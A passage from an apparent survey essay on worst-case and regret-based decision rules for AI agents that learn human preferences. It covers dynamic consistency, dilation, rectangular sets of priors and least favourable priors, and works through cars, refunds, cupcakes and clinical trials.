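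For language models, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes a reward model that tracks its own uncertainty and uses it to choose which responses people should compare. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts by considering expert demonstrations that minimise the learner's average regret, which is the same as maximising its average return, but settles on a criterion based on expected information gain instead.

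Recent work still uses parts of the older approach. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) works with the set of policies that could still be best given the data, much as Oh and Kim do. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) use worst-case regret as a training objective in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

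### Letting evidence discount some priors

In Regan and Boutilier's work, the user rules out candidate rewards by answering questions, but most evidence only makes some of them less likely. Halpern and Leung illustrate the difficulty with a robot that has fallen downstairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. If the stairs were ten feet high, one cupcake is broken, and if they were fifteen feet high, ten are. The customer will tolerate one broken cupcake but not ten.

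| Action | One broken | Ten broken | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 |
| Go back for more | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Stop and count | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 |

An averaging robot counts the cupcakes if it thinks both heights equally likely, but a credence of 0.51 in either height is enough to make it continue or go back without counting. A regret robot counts them. Suppose a passer-by truthfully reports that the first 990 cupcakes are intact. If ten were broken, they would all have to be among the last ten, which would be an extraordinary coincidence. But if the regret robot has two priors, each certain of one height, applying Bayes' rule to each separately changes neither, so the robot still stops to count.

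Halpern and Leung therefore give each prior P a weight α(P) between 0 and 1, with the largest weight set to 1. In terms of candidate preferences, the agent minimises

max over P of α(P) Σᵥ P(v) R(a, v).

After an observation, the agent updates each prior by Bayes' rule and multiplies that prior's weight by the probability it gave the observation. It then rescales the weights so the largest is 1 again. If the passer-by vouches for only the first 100 cupcakes, that report had a probability of 0.9 if one cupcake was broken and about 0.35 if ten were. The second prior's weight therefore falls to about 0.39. The largest weighted regret of continuing falls to about 3,900, which is below the 4,999 for counting, so the robot continues.

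The same thing happens with the cars. If the agent has one prior that is certain of v1 and another that is certain of v2, both with a weight of 1, it buys the compromise. After o1, the weight of the second prior falls to one third, so the fast car scores 5/3 and the compromise scores 2. An agent that doesn't randomise then buys the fast car. But it is still more cautious than an averaging agent that started with even credences. If the signal were right only 65% of the time, the averaging agent would buy the fast car after o1, while the weighted agent would still buy the compromise.

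This rule is ordinary minimax expected regret when every weight is 1, and expected utility maximization when there is only one prior. Evidence moves the agent from minimax expected regret towards expected utility maximization. If the observations come from a source that doesn't change, the weights of the priors closest to the truth almost surely approach 1 and the other weights approach 0. An earlier proposal by Epstein and Schneider has a similar effect by discarding priors whose relative likelihood falls below a threshold, but it requires choosing that threshold.

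Both conditions are hard to meet for an agent learning what people want. The source changes if the person's tastes change or a different person starts giving the feedback. Two candidates that predict the same behaviour also keep the same relative weight however long the agent watches, so between those two it remains an ordinary regret agent. This seems sensible, because the agent stays cautious exactly where evidence can't help it.

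Even with the weights, regret still depends on the menu. Halpern and Leung show that their updating method satisfies a form of dynamic consistency if the menu is adjusted in the right way when the agent learns something. But the agent's own earlier choices can also remove options, which changes what it regrets and may lead it to abandon its plan. Hayashi (2008) examines this problem in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*.

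## How a worst-case plan comes apart when the agent learns

An averaging agent buys the same car whether it plans in advance or chooses after the signal, but a worst-case agent can adopt a plan because of what it guarantees and then prefer a different action once the signal arrives.

### Following the signal, then ignoring it

In the car example, following the signal yields an expected 3.75 under either preference, while always buying the compromise yields 3. *Minimax as an approach to reduced impact AI* suggests on this basis that a worst-case agent might learn what people want without committing to a prior. That is true only if the agent carries out its plan.

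Suppose the agent sees o1 and works out its choice afresh. Its set of priors contains every credence in v1 from 0 to 1, and it applies Bayes' rule to each one separately, which is called prior-by-prior updating. A credence of p becomes

0.75p / (0.75p + 0.25(1 − p)) = 3p / (1 + 2p).

Updating leaves credences of 0 and 1 unchanged, and the updated credences still fill the whole range between them. The fast car and the safe car could therefore each be worth 0, while the compromise is worth 3, so the agent buys the compromise. It does the same after o2. Choosing afresh therefore leaves it 0.75 worse off under either preference.

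More signals would not help. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) describes an agent that knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.25 and 0.75. If the agent updates prior by prior, its range for the next flip is still 0.25 to 0.75 after a hundred flips.

Leaving out the extreme priors only partly solves the problem. If the agent's credences in v1 range from 0.2 to 0.8, o1 raises them to between about 0.43 and 0.92. The fast car then scores about 2.1, so the agent still buys the compromise. A second o1 would raise the lowest credence to about 0.69, and the agent would buy the fast car. The agent will follow a single signal in either direction only if all its prior credences in v1 are between one third and two thirds.

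The plan has a good guarantee because its successes offset its failures under each preference. If v2 is true, following the signal fails after o1 but succeeds after o2, which is three times as likely. Once o1 has arrived, the agent no longer counts what it would have gained after o2, so it guards against v2. After o2, it would guard against v1 instead, even though each buyer on its list has the same preference whichever signal arrives.

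### Consistency of the plan and of the whole ranking

Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, distinguish two properties that such an agent can lack. A decision problem is time consistent if the plans that are best in advance are exactly those that are still best after every observation. Dynamic consistency, as they use the term, applies to the agent's whole ranking of plans. It requires that if the agent would rank plan A at least as high as plan B whatever it observed, it also ranks A at least as high as B before it observes anything. If the agent would strictly prefer A after every observation, it must strictly prefer A in advance.

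The car agent violates both conditions. Before it sees the signal, it strictly prefers following the signal to always buying the compromise, but after either signal it strictly prefers always buying the compromise.

In general, neither property implies the other. Suppose the signal is useless, because it is right only half the time, and the buyer could also keep an old car worth 1 under both preferences. The agent plans to buy the compromise and still wants to after either signal, so its choice is time consistent, but its ranking of the other plans is not. Before the signal, the agent prefers following it to keeping the old car, because following it is worth 2.5 under either preference. After o1, following the signal means buying the fast car, which could be worth 0, so the agent would rather keep the old one. This reversal does no harm while the compromise is for sale. If the compromise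 sells out, an agent that can't randomise will plan to follow the signal and then keep the old car.

*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) reviews the standard result that an agent that maximises expected utility both before and after an observation is dynamically consistent exactly when it acts as though it applies Bayes' rule to some account of how the signals arise. That account can be wrong, so the agent's consistency is no evidence that its designers were right to assume that the signal is correct three times in four.

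Inconsistency also causes problems for programs that plan by working backwards from the last step, replacing each later choice with its value. This method relies on the law of iterated expectation, under which an average equals the average of the averages that the agent would calculate after each possible observation. Giang (2012), in *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief*, identifies dynamic consistency with this law. For the worst-case car agent, the value after either signal is 3, so working backwards gives 3 for the whole problem, and the program never finds the plan that guarantees 3.75.

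### When an observation widens the range of beliefs

An agent can also do worse after an observation than it would have done without one. Grünwald and Halpern's example of this can be restated in terms of preferences. An assistant has to guess whether a customer wants a refund or a replacement, and a wrong guess incurs a loss of 1. It knows that two thirds of customers want a refund. It can also see which of two web browsers the customer uses, but it doesn't know how browsers relate to preferences.

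Before the assistant sees the browser, its best worst-case plan is to guess "refund" for either browser, which has an expected loss of 1/3. No plan guarantees a smaller expected loss, because the browser may have nothing to do with the preference. But once the assistant has seen the browser, the chance that this customer wants a refund could be anything from 0 to 1. For instance, the customers who use this browser might be exactly those who want replacements. Either guess could now be certain to be wrong, so the assistant tosses a coin and has an expected loss of 1/2. It can predict that it would do this for either browser, so it would accept an extra expected loss of up to 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 to avoid finding out which one the customer uses. Similar reasoning could lead an agent to avoid consulting people.

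Statisticians call this widening of beliefs dilation. Grünwald and Halpern illustrate it with an example from the statistician Peter Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in any way. The chance that the second toss lands heads is one half before the first toss, but afterward it could be anything from 0 to 1, whichever way the first toss landed.

Dilation can occur even if the agent knows a good deal about how the observation arises. In an example from *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2018), the first ball comes from an urn with one red ball and one green ball. If it is red, the second ball comes from urn I, and if it is green, from urn II. Urns I and II each have 12 balls. Urn I has at least four red and two green, and urn II has at least four green and two red. The agent bets $1 that the first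 ball was red, but sees only the second ball.

Before the agent sees anything, the bet is worth 1/2. If the second ball is red, the worst case is that urn I has four red balls and urn II has eight, so the chance that the first ball was red is 4/12, or 1/3. If the second ball is green, the worst case is that urn I has two green balls and urn II has ten, so the chance is 2/12, or 1/6. The bet loses value whichever color the agent sees, but the two worst cases require different contents for the same urns, just as the car agent guards against a different preference after each signal.

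Dilation also explains why the car agent changes its mind, although its range of credences in v1 does not widen. The plan's value depends on the chance that the signal is right. In advance, this chance is 0.75 under every prior, so the plan is worth 3.75. After o1, the signal is right only if v1 is true, and the agent's credences in v1 run from 0 to 1, so its credences that the signal is right now do too.

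Grünwald and Halpern accept that dilation can be reasonable. The assistant knows less about customers who use a particular browser than about customers in general. The problem arises when it applies the worst-case rule to the wider range as though nothing else constrained that range.

### A bookie who chooses before or after the signal

Grünwald and Halpern explain the conflict by imagining a bookie who chooses a distribution from the agent's set and gains whatever the agent loses. The agent's best strategy depends on when the bookie chooses.

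If the bookie must choose before the signal, its best strategy in the car example is to make v1 and v2 equally likely. The signal then carries information about the buyer, so the agent should follow it. If the bookie chooses after seeing the signal, the agent learns nothing from o1 about the bookie's choice. The bookie can pick v2 whenever the agent is inclined to buy the fast car, so the agent should buy the compromise.

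The strategy chosen before the signal and the one chosen after it are each right for their own game. Grünwald and Halpern conclude that there is no real inconsistency as long as the agent keeps track of which game it is playing. They also explain that information can hurt the agent because a bookie who chooses after the signal sees it too, and may benefit more from it than the agent does.

Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge that few agents face an actual bookie, but designers can still use the timing of the bookie's choice to decide which calculation fits their case. A buyer's tastes normally exist before the buyer answers a question about them, which matches the bookie who chooses first. The bookie who chooses after seeing the agent's evidence matches cases where somebody can see that evidence and then change what it was about, such as a dealer who reads the buyer's answer before deciding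 which cars to tamper with.

*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) represents choosing by the worst case after seeing the data as choosing in advance by the worst case over a larger set of beliefs. In the car example, the larger set includes the belief that the signal is always wrong, in which case following it yields nothing. An agent that recalculates its choice after seeing the signal therefore acts as if it no longer trusted the 0.75 figure its designers gave it. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) proves that an agent can keep to its worst-case plan only if its rule for choosing after seeing the data agrees with Bayesian updating of the least favourable prior.

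### Regret and the options already given up

Minimax regret has the same problem. Following the signal has an expected regret of 1.25 under either preference, compared with 2 for always buying the compromise. The agent therefore plans to follow the signal. After the agent observes o1, prior-by-prior updating again rules nothing out, and the agent switches to the compromise.

The weights that Halpern and Leung attach to priors prevent this switch if the agent doesn't randomise, but they no longer prevent it when the signal is right only 65% of the time. Following the signal then has an expected regret of 1.75, which is still lower than 2, but the weighted agent buys the compromise after o1.

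Regret depends on the menu, which shrinks as the agent acts, so Halpern and Leung ask whether options the agent has already given up should still count. In their example, a student has an exam in two days and can study on both days, play and then study, or play on both. The following values satisfy their conditions.

| Plan | Exam is hard | Exam is easy | Largest regret, counting all plans | Largest regret on day two, counting only open plans |
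|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study, study | 9 | 0 | 7 | – |
| Play, study | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Play, play | 2 | 7 | 7 | 2 |

On the first day, the student plans to play that day and study the next. By the second day, studying on both days is no longer possible. If the student leaves that option out of the comparison, the best available result for a hard exam falls from 9 to 4, and playing again now has a smaller regret than studying. The student then abandons the original plan despite having learned nothing about the exam. If the student still counts the lost option, studying still has a regret of 5, compared with 7 for playing again, so the student studies.

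Halpern and Leung prove that an agent never reverses its preferences in this way if it learns nothing new and keeps every original option in the comparison. If the agent leaves out options it can no longer take, some reversals are unavoidable. Had the student never been able to study on both days, the best plan would have been to play on both. On the second day, the student has the same options whether or not studying on both days was ever possible. A student who considers only those options must act the same way in both cases, and so must break the plan in one of them.

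Counting lost options keeps the student in the exam example from procrastinating, and people do judge a new job against the career they might have had. There is also a case for ignoring lost options, since nobody can choose them any more. But once the agent can learn, counting them is not enough to make it keep to its plan. The car agent gives up no options before the signal arrives, and it still changes its plan.

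### Whether changing course is irrational

Sets of priors were supposed to justify the choices in Ellsberg's examples. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue that these reversals discredit those choices. Their test of rationality is whether people would stand by their choices after seeing all the implications. They apply this test to several ways of dealing with a coming change of mind, but their criticism does not cover minimax regret.

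A naive agent does not predict that it will abandon its plan after seeing the signal. Suppose the car agent can buy the signal for 0.5. It expects to follow the signal, which would guarantee 3.25 after the fee. Buying the compromise without the signal would give it only 3, so it buys the signal. It then buys the compromise anyway and ends up with 2.5 whichever preference is true, 0.5 less than if it had never bought the signal.

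A sophisticated agent foresees the change and plans around it. The car agent would then place no value on the signal, and the assistant handling refunds would accept a loss to avoid seeing the customer's browser. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find it especially odd to avoid information here, because the agent was cautious for lack of information. They accept that a smoker may sensibly throw away cigarettes, because reasoning does not remove the craving, but the cautious agent is protecting itself from its own way of thinking about uncertainty, which it could change.

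An agent could instead stick to its plan whatever it learns. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that its choices then depend on sunk costs. Their example uses coloured balls but has the same structure as the lunch order for one of 90 employees, where 30 eat only vegetables and each of the other 60 eats either only fish or only meat. Suppose a suitable meal is worth 10 and the caterer charges 3 to add a meat dish. The assistant will learn whether the guest eats meat before choosing between vegetables and fish. Its best plan is to pay for the meat dish and serve fish to a guest who doesn't eat meat. This plan is worth an expected 20/3 − 3, or about 3.7, compared with about 3.3 for declining the meat dish and serving vegetables.

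If the meat dish costs 4, paying for it is worth only about 2.7, so the assistant declines and serves vegetables. An assistant that keeps to its plans therefore serves the same guest fish or vegetables depending on an earlier price, even though that price gives no information about what the guest eats.

Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that an agent free to make Ellsberg's choices must give up some dynamic consistency or some consequentialism, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. He agrees that naive choice is irrational, because it can leave the agent worse off in every case. But if an agent has thought about its other preferences and still holds them, he thinks the charge of irrationality reflects the critics' own taste.

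Siniscalchi also denies that a sophisticated agent dislikes information. An agent that can bind itself to a plan never loses by learning more, because it can always bind itself to ignore what it learns. When an agent that can't bind itself refuses information, it gives up something useful to keep control of its later choice. In the car example, the signal is worth 0.75 to an agent that can commit to following it and nothing to one that can't. Nehring, commenting on the same dispute, goes further and argues that robust choice legitimately depends on context, so it should not have to satisfy the usual consistency conditions.

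Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain the choices people make in Ellsberg's experiments as a misapplied habit. The habit serves people well when an opponent can manipulate the odds, but they wrongly carry it over to experiments where nobody can. This fits the two games with the bookie. Recalculating the choice after the signal makes sense if someone may respond to the signal, but it is a mistake if the buyer's preference was fixed from the start.

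Siniscalchi's defence is strongest for people who choose for themselves and accept the results, but an assistant chooses for somebody else. Before the signal arrives, a buyer with either preference can expect 3.75 if the assistant keeps to its plan and 3 if it switches, so the assistant can't justify switching as caution for the buyer's sake. The change of mind about refunds is easier to defend, because always guessing "refund" is wrong for the third of customers who want a replacement, while the coin toss is right for them half the time.

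## When a worst-case plan agrees with Bayesian updating

Before the signal arrives, the worst-case agent in the car example makes the same plan as an averaging agent with even credences. They agree because every best worst-case plan has a prior under which a Bayesian agent would be content to carry it out. For certain sets of priors, even a worst-case agent that updates each prior separately never wants to abandon its plan.

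### The prior behind the plan

Treating the decision as a game, as Wald did, makes the agreement easy to prove. The agent picks a plan π, which may be randomised, and an opponent, usually called Nature, picks a prior P over the candidate preferences. The plan has expected worth U(π, v) if v is true. Nature's payoff is −U(π, v) against a worst-case agent, and the best expected worth available under v minus U(π, v) against a regret agent. Both payoffs have the form c(v) − U(π, v), where c(v) does not depend on the plan.

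Let EU(π, P) be the average of U(π, v) under P. The minimax theorem states that, with finitely many candidates, observations and options,

max over π of min over P of EU(π, P) = min over P of max over π of EU(π, P).

The left side is the best guarantee any plan offers. The right side is what an averaging agent can expect under a least favourable prior. The left side cannot be larger than the right, because Nature moves second there and can respond to the plan. According to the theorem, the two sides are equal, so Nature gains nothing by moving second. A plan π* and a prior P* that achieve this common value form a saddle point, where neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. The same holds for regret once c(v) is included.

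In the car example, the best guarantee is 3.75. An averaging agent also expects 3.75 if its credence in v1 is from one third to two thirds, and more outside that range. At 0.7, it expects about 3.83. So every credence from one third to two thirds is least favourable, and each supports following the signal. The same credences are least favourable for minimax regret, because the best car is worth 5 under both preferences.

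*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* shows that the agreement survives the observation. The expected utility of the plan under P* is

EU(π*, P*) = Σₒ P*(o) Σᵥ P*(v | o) v(π*(o)).

Suppose that, after some observation with a positive probability under P*, another option had a higher expected utility than the plan's response. If the agent switched to that option after that observation and changed nothing else, one term of the sum would rise and the others would stay the same, so the new plan would beat π* under P*. But π* is a best reply to P*, so no such option exists. The argument also covers regret, since the average of c(v) is the same for every plan. It requires that the agent can change one response without affecting the others, which would not be true if, say, all the responses drew on one budget.

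The assistant that guesses whether a customer wants a refund fits this pattern. One least favourable belief is that a customer's browser is unrelated to their preference. Someone who believed this would still think the customer had a two-thirds chance of wanting a refund after seeing the browser, and would guess "refund", as planned. Grünwald and Halpern prove more generally that at least one best worst-case plan ignores the observation if, for every distribution of preferences the agent considers possible, its set includes a case with that distribution where the observation is unrelated to the preferences.

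This argument makes a worst-case plan look Bayesian, but the least favourable prior changes with the options and the decision rule, whereas an averaging agent uses the same prior for every decision. If the compromise sells out, the range of least favourable credences in v1 widens to between one quarter and three quarters. When v2 is multiplied by 10 and no signal is coming, the least favourable credence is about 0.94 for the worst-case rule and about 0.87 for minimax regret.

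The least favourable prior also does not always single out the worst-case plan. At a credence of one third, buying the compromise after o1 and the safe car after o2 has the same average value as following the signal, but it guarantees only 2.25. Designers who computed a least favourable prior and gave it to an averaging agent would therefore also have to tell the agent how to break ties.

### A trial in which the plan picks the wrong treatment

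If the least favourable prior need not be anyone's belief, someone who has seen the data may find it absurd. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* develops an example from Stoye in which this happens. A trial compares an old treatment with a new one, assigning each patient by a fair coin toss. A decision-maker must then choose one treatment for everyone else.

One rule that minimises the largest regret is to count the successes on the new treatment and the failures on the old one. If the total is more than half the number of patients, the decision-maker chooses the new treatment, and if it is less than half, the old one. Suppose the true success rates are s₀ for the old treatment and s₁ for the new. Each patient adds one to the count with probability

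½s₁ + ½(1 − s₀) = ½ + ½(s₁ − s₀).

The chance of a wrong choice therefore depends only on the gap between the two rates. The expected regret is the size of the gap multiplied by that chance. This product is small when the gap is tiny, because a mistake then does little harm, and also when the gap is large, because mistakes are then rare. With 1,100 patients, expected regret peaks at about 0.005, when the gap is about 0.023. Every least favourable prior puts all its probability on gaps of this size.

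Suppose that 1,000 patients received the old treatment and 550 of them recovered, while 100 received the new one and 99 recovered. Adding the 99 who recovered on the new treatment to the 450 who did not recover on the old one gives a count of 549. This is less than half the number of patients, 550, so the rule picks the old treatment. Yet the new treatment's recovery rate was higher by 0.44, with a standard error of about 0.019.

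A Bayesian who held the least favourable prior from Stoye's proof would agree with the rule. Under that prior, one treatment works about 51.1% of the time and the other about 48.9%, and each is equally likely to be the better one. Each patient's outcome is then weak evidence for one treatment, and 551 outcomes favour the old treatment while 549 favour the new one. The Bayesian is then about 52% confident that the old treatment is better. But nobody who had seen 99 recoveries in 100 would believe that the new treatment works only half the time. Other least favourable priors are no more plausible, because they all require a gap of 0.023 between the two success rates.

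The example is extreme, since a fair coin would almost never give one treatment to 1,000 patients and the other to 100. The rule can respond badly to such data because doing so hardly raises its expected regret. The paper therefore also applies the rule to a real experiment, in which researchers told some Saudi men how widely other men supported women working outside the home. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 men who received this information signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 1 of the 16 others. The count is 7 + 15 = 22 out of 46, so the rule withholds the information, even though a one-sided test of whether it increases sign-ups gives p = 0.041.

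There were 18 such subgroups, two at the 5% significance level and another 16 at the 10% level. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because the subgroups overlap and come from many combinations of twelve characteristics, so some differences of this size would appear by chance. The subgroups do show that modest imbalances between the two groups can make the rule and a conventional test disagree.

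Another example in the paper has no imbalance. Two studies estimate the benefit of a policy, each with a standard error of 1. The benefit in the target population may differ from the true benefit in the first study's population by up to 2, and from that in the second's by up to 1. The estimates are 5 and −0.05. The minimax regret rule uses only the second study, which is more relevant, so it rejects the policy. But subtracting 1.96 standard errors and the full allowance of 2 from the first estimate still leaves a benefit of 1.04. Adding 1.96 standard errors and the full allowance of 1 to the second estimate gives a benefit of 2.91. Under every least favourable prior, the policy's true effect is about 1.13 or −1.13, and the first study overestimated the benefit in its own population by nearly two standard errors or more.

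The paper suggests that designers test a worst-case plan by updating the least favourable prior on data the agent might see and asking whether a sensible person could hold the resulting credences. The car agent's plan passes, because an even credence in v1 and v2 is a reasonable starting point and 0.75 is a reasonable credence after o1. The trial rule fails after the data above, and it would then be hard to defend keeping to it merely because it has a good guarantee on average over data that did not occur.

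### Rectangular sets of priors

An agent that keeps its whole set of priors and updates each one needs a stronger condition. By a standard result, an averaging agent is dynamically consistent exactly when it updates by Bayes' rule. Epstein and Schneider (2003) prove in *Recursive multiple-priors* that an agent satisfying Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms at every point is dynamically consistent exactly when its set of priors is rectangular and it updates prior by prior.

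Each prior is a joint distribution over what the agent will observe and what people want. It gives a prediction about the observation and an updated belief about what people want for each possible observation. A set of priors is rectangular if it includes every prior formed by combining one member's prediction with other members' updated beliefs, even when the beliefs for different observations come from different members.

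In the car example, the set containing every credence in v1 isn't rectangular. Under one member, o1 and o2 are equally likely. After o1, the agent's updated set includes certainty in v2, and after o2 it includes certainty in v1. A rectangular set would have to contain the distribution that combines these three, under which the signal is always wrong. The original set doesn't contain that distribution, because under every member the signal is right three times in four.

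Rectangularity works because it lets the agent calculate the worst case one observation at a time. Let m be a prediction about the observation, and let Wₒ(a) be the lowest expected utility of option a among the updated beliefs after o. For a rectangular set, the guarantee of plan π is

min over m of Σₒ m(o) Wₒ(π(o)).

Each response appears in only one term, as it does for an averaging agent. So a plan that picks the option with the highest Wₒ after every observation has the best guarantee in advance. Grünwald and Halpern prove this for any loss function, provided there are finitely many observations and options.

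The reverse also holds if every prior gives every observation a positive probability. Each plan that is best in advance is then also best afterwards, because improving any response would raise the sum whichever prediction is the worst. Without this condition, a plan that is best in advance can include a poor response to an observation that some prior gives zero probability.

Grünwald and Halpern construct such a case, which can be adapted to an assistant guessing whether a guest wants soup, salad or pasta. A wrong guess has a loss of 1. Under one prior, half the guests leave a note, and a guest who leaves one wants soup with probability 0.5, salad with 0.4 and pasta with 0.1. Under the other prior, nobody leaves a note. Under both, guests without a note are equally likely to want each dish. The largest expected loss is at least 2/3 whatever the assistant plans, because under the second prior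 every guess has a 2/3 chance of being wrong. Planning to guess "salad" after a note doesn't raise it above 2/3, so that plan is among the best in advance. Once a note arrives, the assistant knows that the first prior is right and guesses "soup" instead. The set of priors is rectangular, and the change of plan does no harm.

Grünwald and Halpern prove that prior-by-prior updating is calibrated if the rectangular set is also convex, meaning that it includes all averages of its members. Roughly, if the agent groups all the observations that lead it to the same range of beliefs, that range is also correct for the group. The refund assistant's updating is not calibrated. After seeing either browser, it thinks the chance that the customer wants a refund could be anything from 0 to 1. But the two browsers together cover all customers, and the assistant knows that exactly two thirds of them want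 a refund.

Knowledge of this kind often rules out a rectangular set. Of the 90 employees in the earlier example, 30 eat only vegetables and the rest eat only fish or only meat. The assistant will learn whether the guest eats meat. As far as it knows, up to two thirds of the employees could eat meat. It is also possible that nobody does, in which case only a third of those who don't eat meat eat vegetables. A rectangular set would have to include a prior that combines these proportions, so that two thirds of the employees eat meat and only a third of the remaining 30 eat vegetables. That prior implies 10 vegetable eaters, although the assistant knows that there are 30. *Dynamically consistent preferences under imprecise probabilistic information* concludes more generally that an agent that insists on consistency may have to adopt priors that contradict the information it was given.

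### Consistency without a rectangular set

Rectangularity guarantees consistency, but a worst-case agent can be consistent in a particular problem without it. Suppose the car agent's credences in v1 range from a to 1 − a. Before the agent sees the signal, a plan to follow it guarantees 3.75 whatever a is. After o1, the lowest credence in v1, and therefore the lowest chance that the signal was right, is 3a/(1 + 2a). By symmetry, the same holds for v2 after o2.

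| a | Lowest chance that the signal was right | Score for following it | Score for the compromise | Choice after the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 3 | Follow |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 3.33 | 3 | Follow |
| 1/3 | 0.60 | 3.00 | 3 | Tie |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 2.14 | 3 | Compromise |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Compromise |

The agent keeps its plan if a is above one third, abandons it if a is below one third, and may do either at exactly one third. Only the first of these sets, which has a single member, is rectangular. With a at 0.4, for example, a rectangular set would include a distribution under which the signal is right only two times in three. Following the signal would still be worth 3.33 under that distribution, so adding the missing distributions would lower the guarantee without changing the choice.

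The agent also keeps its plan in these cases because, when a is above one third, the car indicated by the signal is best under every updated prior. An option that is best under every prior also has the highest worst-case score, so the worst-case rule must choose it. Designers can therefore use a simple check that does not require a rectangular set. If the planned response is best under every updated prior after each observation, the agent will carry out its plan.

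Disagreement among the priors doesn't by itself make an agent inconsistent. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, consider a board of experts that ranks one policy above another only if all its members do. This unanimity rule is dynamically consistent when each expert updates by Bayes' rule, though it leaves many policies unranked. The inconsistency can appear when the board uses the worst-case rule to settle the remaining comparisons. After o1, an agent with every credence in v1 could not rank the fast car against the compromise by unanimity, so it would have no reason to abandon its plan, whereas a worst-case agent has to rank them and puts the compromise first.

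Some sets of priors that are not rectangular also support a consistent choice in every problem. Grünwald and Halpern give an example with two priors, each assigning probability 1 to a different preference, and an observation that is a fair coin toss unrelated to either preference. Anything the agent can achieve by responding differently to heads and tails, it can also achieve by randomising, so a response chosen after the toss has as good a guarantee as any plan. This is consistent with Epstein and Schneider's theorem, which is about the agent's whole ranking of plans. The ranking of inferior plans can still change, as with the useless signal in the car example.

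Consistency without rectangularity can be fragile, as Grünwald and Halpern show with the Monty Hall problem. A car is equally likely to be behind each of three doors, and a contestant picks one. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the remaining door. The contestant doesn't know which door the host prefers to open when both hide goats. Always switching wins two times in three whatever the host's preference, so it is the best worst-case plan. After the host opens a door, the chance that the car is behind the contestant's door could be anything from 0 to one half, so switching is still among the best choices.

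If switching has a small cost, always switching is still the best plan in advance. But if the chance that switching wins is exactly one half, the contestant would do slightly better by staying. Someone choosing afresh guards against both possibilities and switches a little less than half the time, which wins the car only about half the time. The set of priors is the same in both versions and isn't rectangular in either, so a tiny change in the payoffs is enough to make the fresh choice differ from the plan.

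### When updating brings in new beliefs

The larger set of beliefs behind a worst-case choice made after an observation is the rectangular hull of the agent's set, which is the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The hull may include beliefs about people's preferences that the agent had ruled out. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* examines when it does not.

Its main example is a decision to approve or reject a policy in one population after a study in another. The policy's effect in the study population is either −2 or 2, with equal probability, and its effect in the target population differs from that by at most 1. In the target population, the policy therefore does 1 to 3 units of harm or 1 to 3 units of good. The decision-maker also believes that the average effect there is zero, so the average harm if the policy is harmful must equal the average good if it is beneficial. This shared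 average, t, could be anything from 1 to 3.

Before the study, approving the policy has an expected value of ½t − ½t = 0, the same as rejecting it. Suppose the study is right three times in four. After a bad result, approval is worth 0.25t − 0.75t = −0.5t, which is −1.5 in the worst case, where t is 3. After a good result, it is worth 0.5t, which is 0.5 in the worst case, where t is 1. The two results are equally likely, so the average of the worst cases is −0.5. By this measure, approving regardless of the result is worse than rejecting, although the same choice was as good as rejecting before the study. The loss grows with the study's accuracy and reaches 1 if the study is always right.

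The decision-maker uses a different t after each result, and so acts as if the policy did 2.5 units of harm when harmful and 1.5 units of good when beneficial. This contradicts the belief that its average effect is zero. Without that belief, there would be no conflict. The harm could then be 3 and the good 1, so approval would be worth −1 in the worst case before the study. The average of the worst cases after the study would also be −1, because the same pair of numbers is the worst after either result.

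More generally, the paper requires that averaging the updated sets over the possible observations gives back the original set. It calls this Aumann plausibility, after the mathematician Robert Aumann's way of averaging sets. A single prior always satisfies the corresponding condition, because a Bayesian's updated beliefs average out to the prior.

The paper proves when a set of priors satisfies the condition, assuming that all priors in the set make the same predictions about the data. Two possibilities belong to the same group if no amount of such data could distinguish them. The agent must have a single probability for each group and, within each group, a set of beliefs that it can choose from independently of its choices in the other groups. The paper calls this partially identified ambiguity. The set without the zero-average belief has this form, but the set with it doesn't, because that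 belief ties the size of the harm to the size of the good.

An assistant can face the same difficulty if it can learn which of two things a person prefers but not how strongly. If its designers assume that the preference has the same unknown strength in either direction, that assumption ties the two groups together, just as the zero-average belief does. If they instead let the strength in each direction vary separately within fixed limits, updating brings in no new beliefs. Designers who want to allow for error around a best guess can satisfy the condition by allowing for it within each group. Applying the same allowance to the whole prior will generally violate the condition, because the probabilities of the groups can then vary too.

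When the condition holds, an agent that plans to choose by the worst case after an observation ranks actions that ignore the observation, in advance, just as it would without that plan. Seeing the observation can still change the ranking, as it can for a Bayesian. A more informative signal is never worth less to the agent than a less informative one, even if the agent chooses by the worst case after seeing the signal. The agent therefore has no reason to avoid information of this kind, which removes one of the most worrying effects of worst-case reasoning.

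Even when the condition holds, the agent may abandon a plan that responds to the signal. With the useless signal in the car example, the updated sets average to the original set, yet following the signal is worth 2.5 before it arrives and could be worth 0 afterward. The paper accepts this extra caution because data can never show that the unknown part of a preference is unrelated to the signal. It objects only to beliefs the agent had already excluded, and concludes that partially identified ambiguity is the only case in which agents should choose by the worst case after seeing the data.

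The theorem does not cover the car example, because a signal of o1 is three times as likely under v1 as under v2, so the priors give different predictions. The theorem applies better to the gap between behaviour and wishes that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. An agent could have one firm set of predictions about what people will do and many accounts of what each pattern of behaviour reveals about their wishes.

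### The order in which the agent learns

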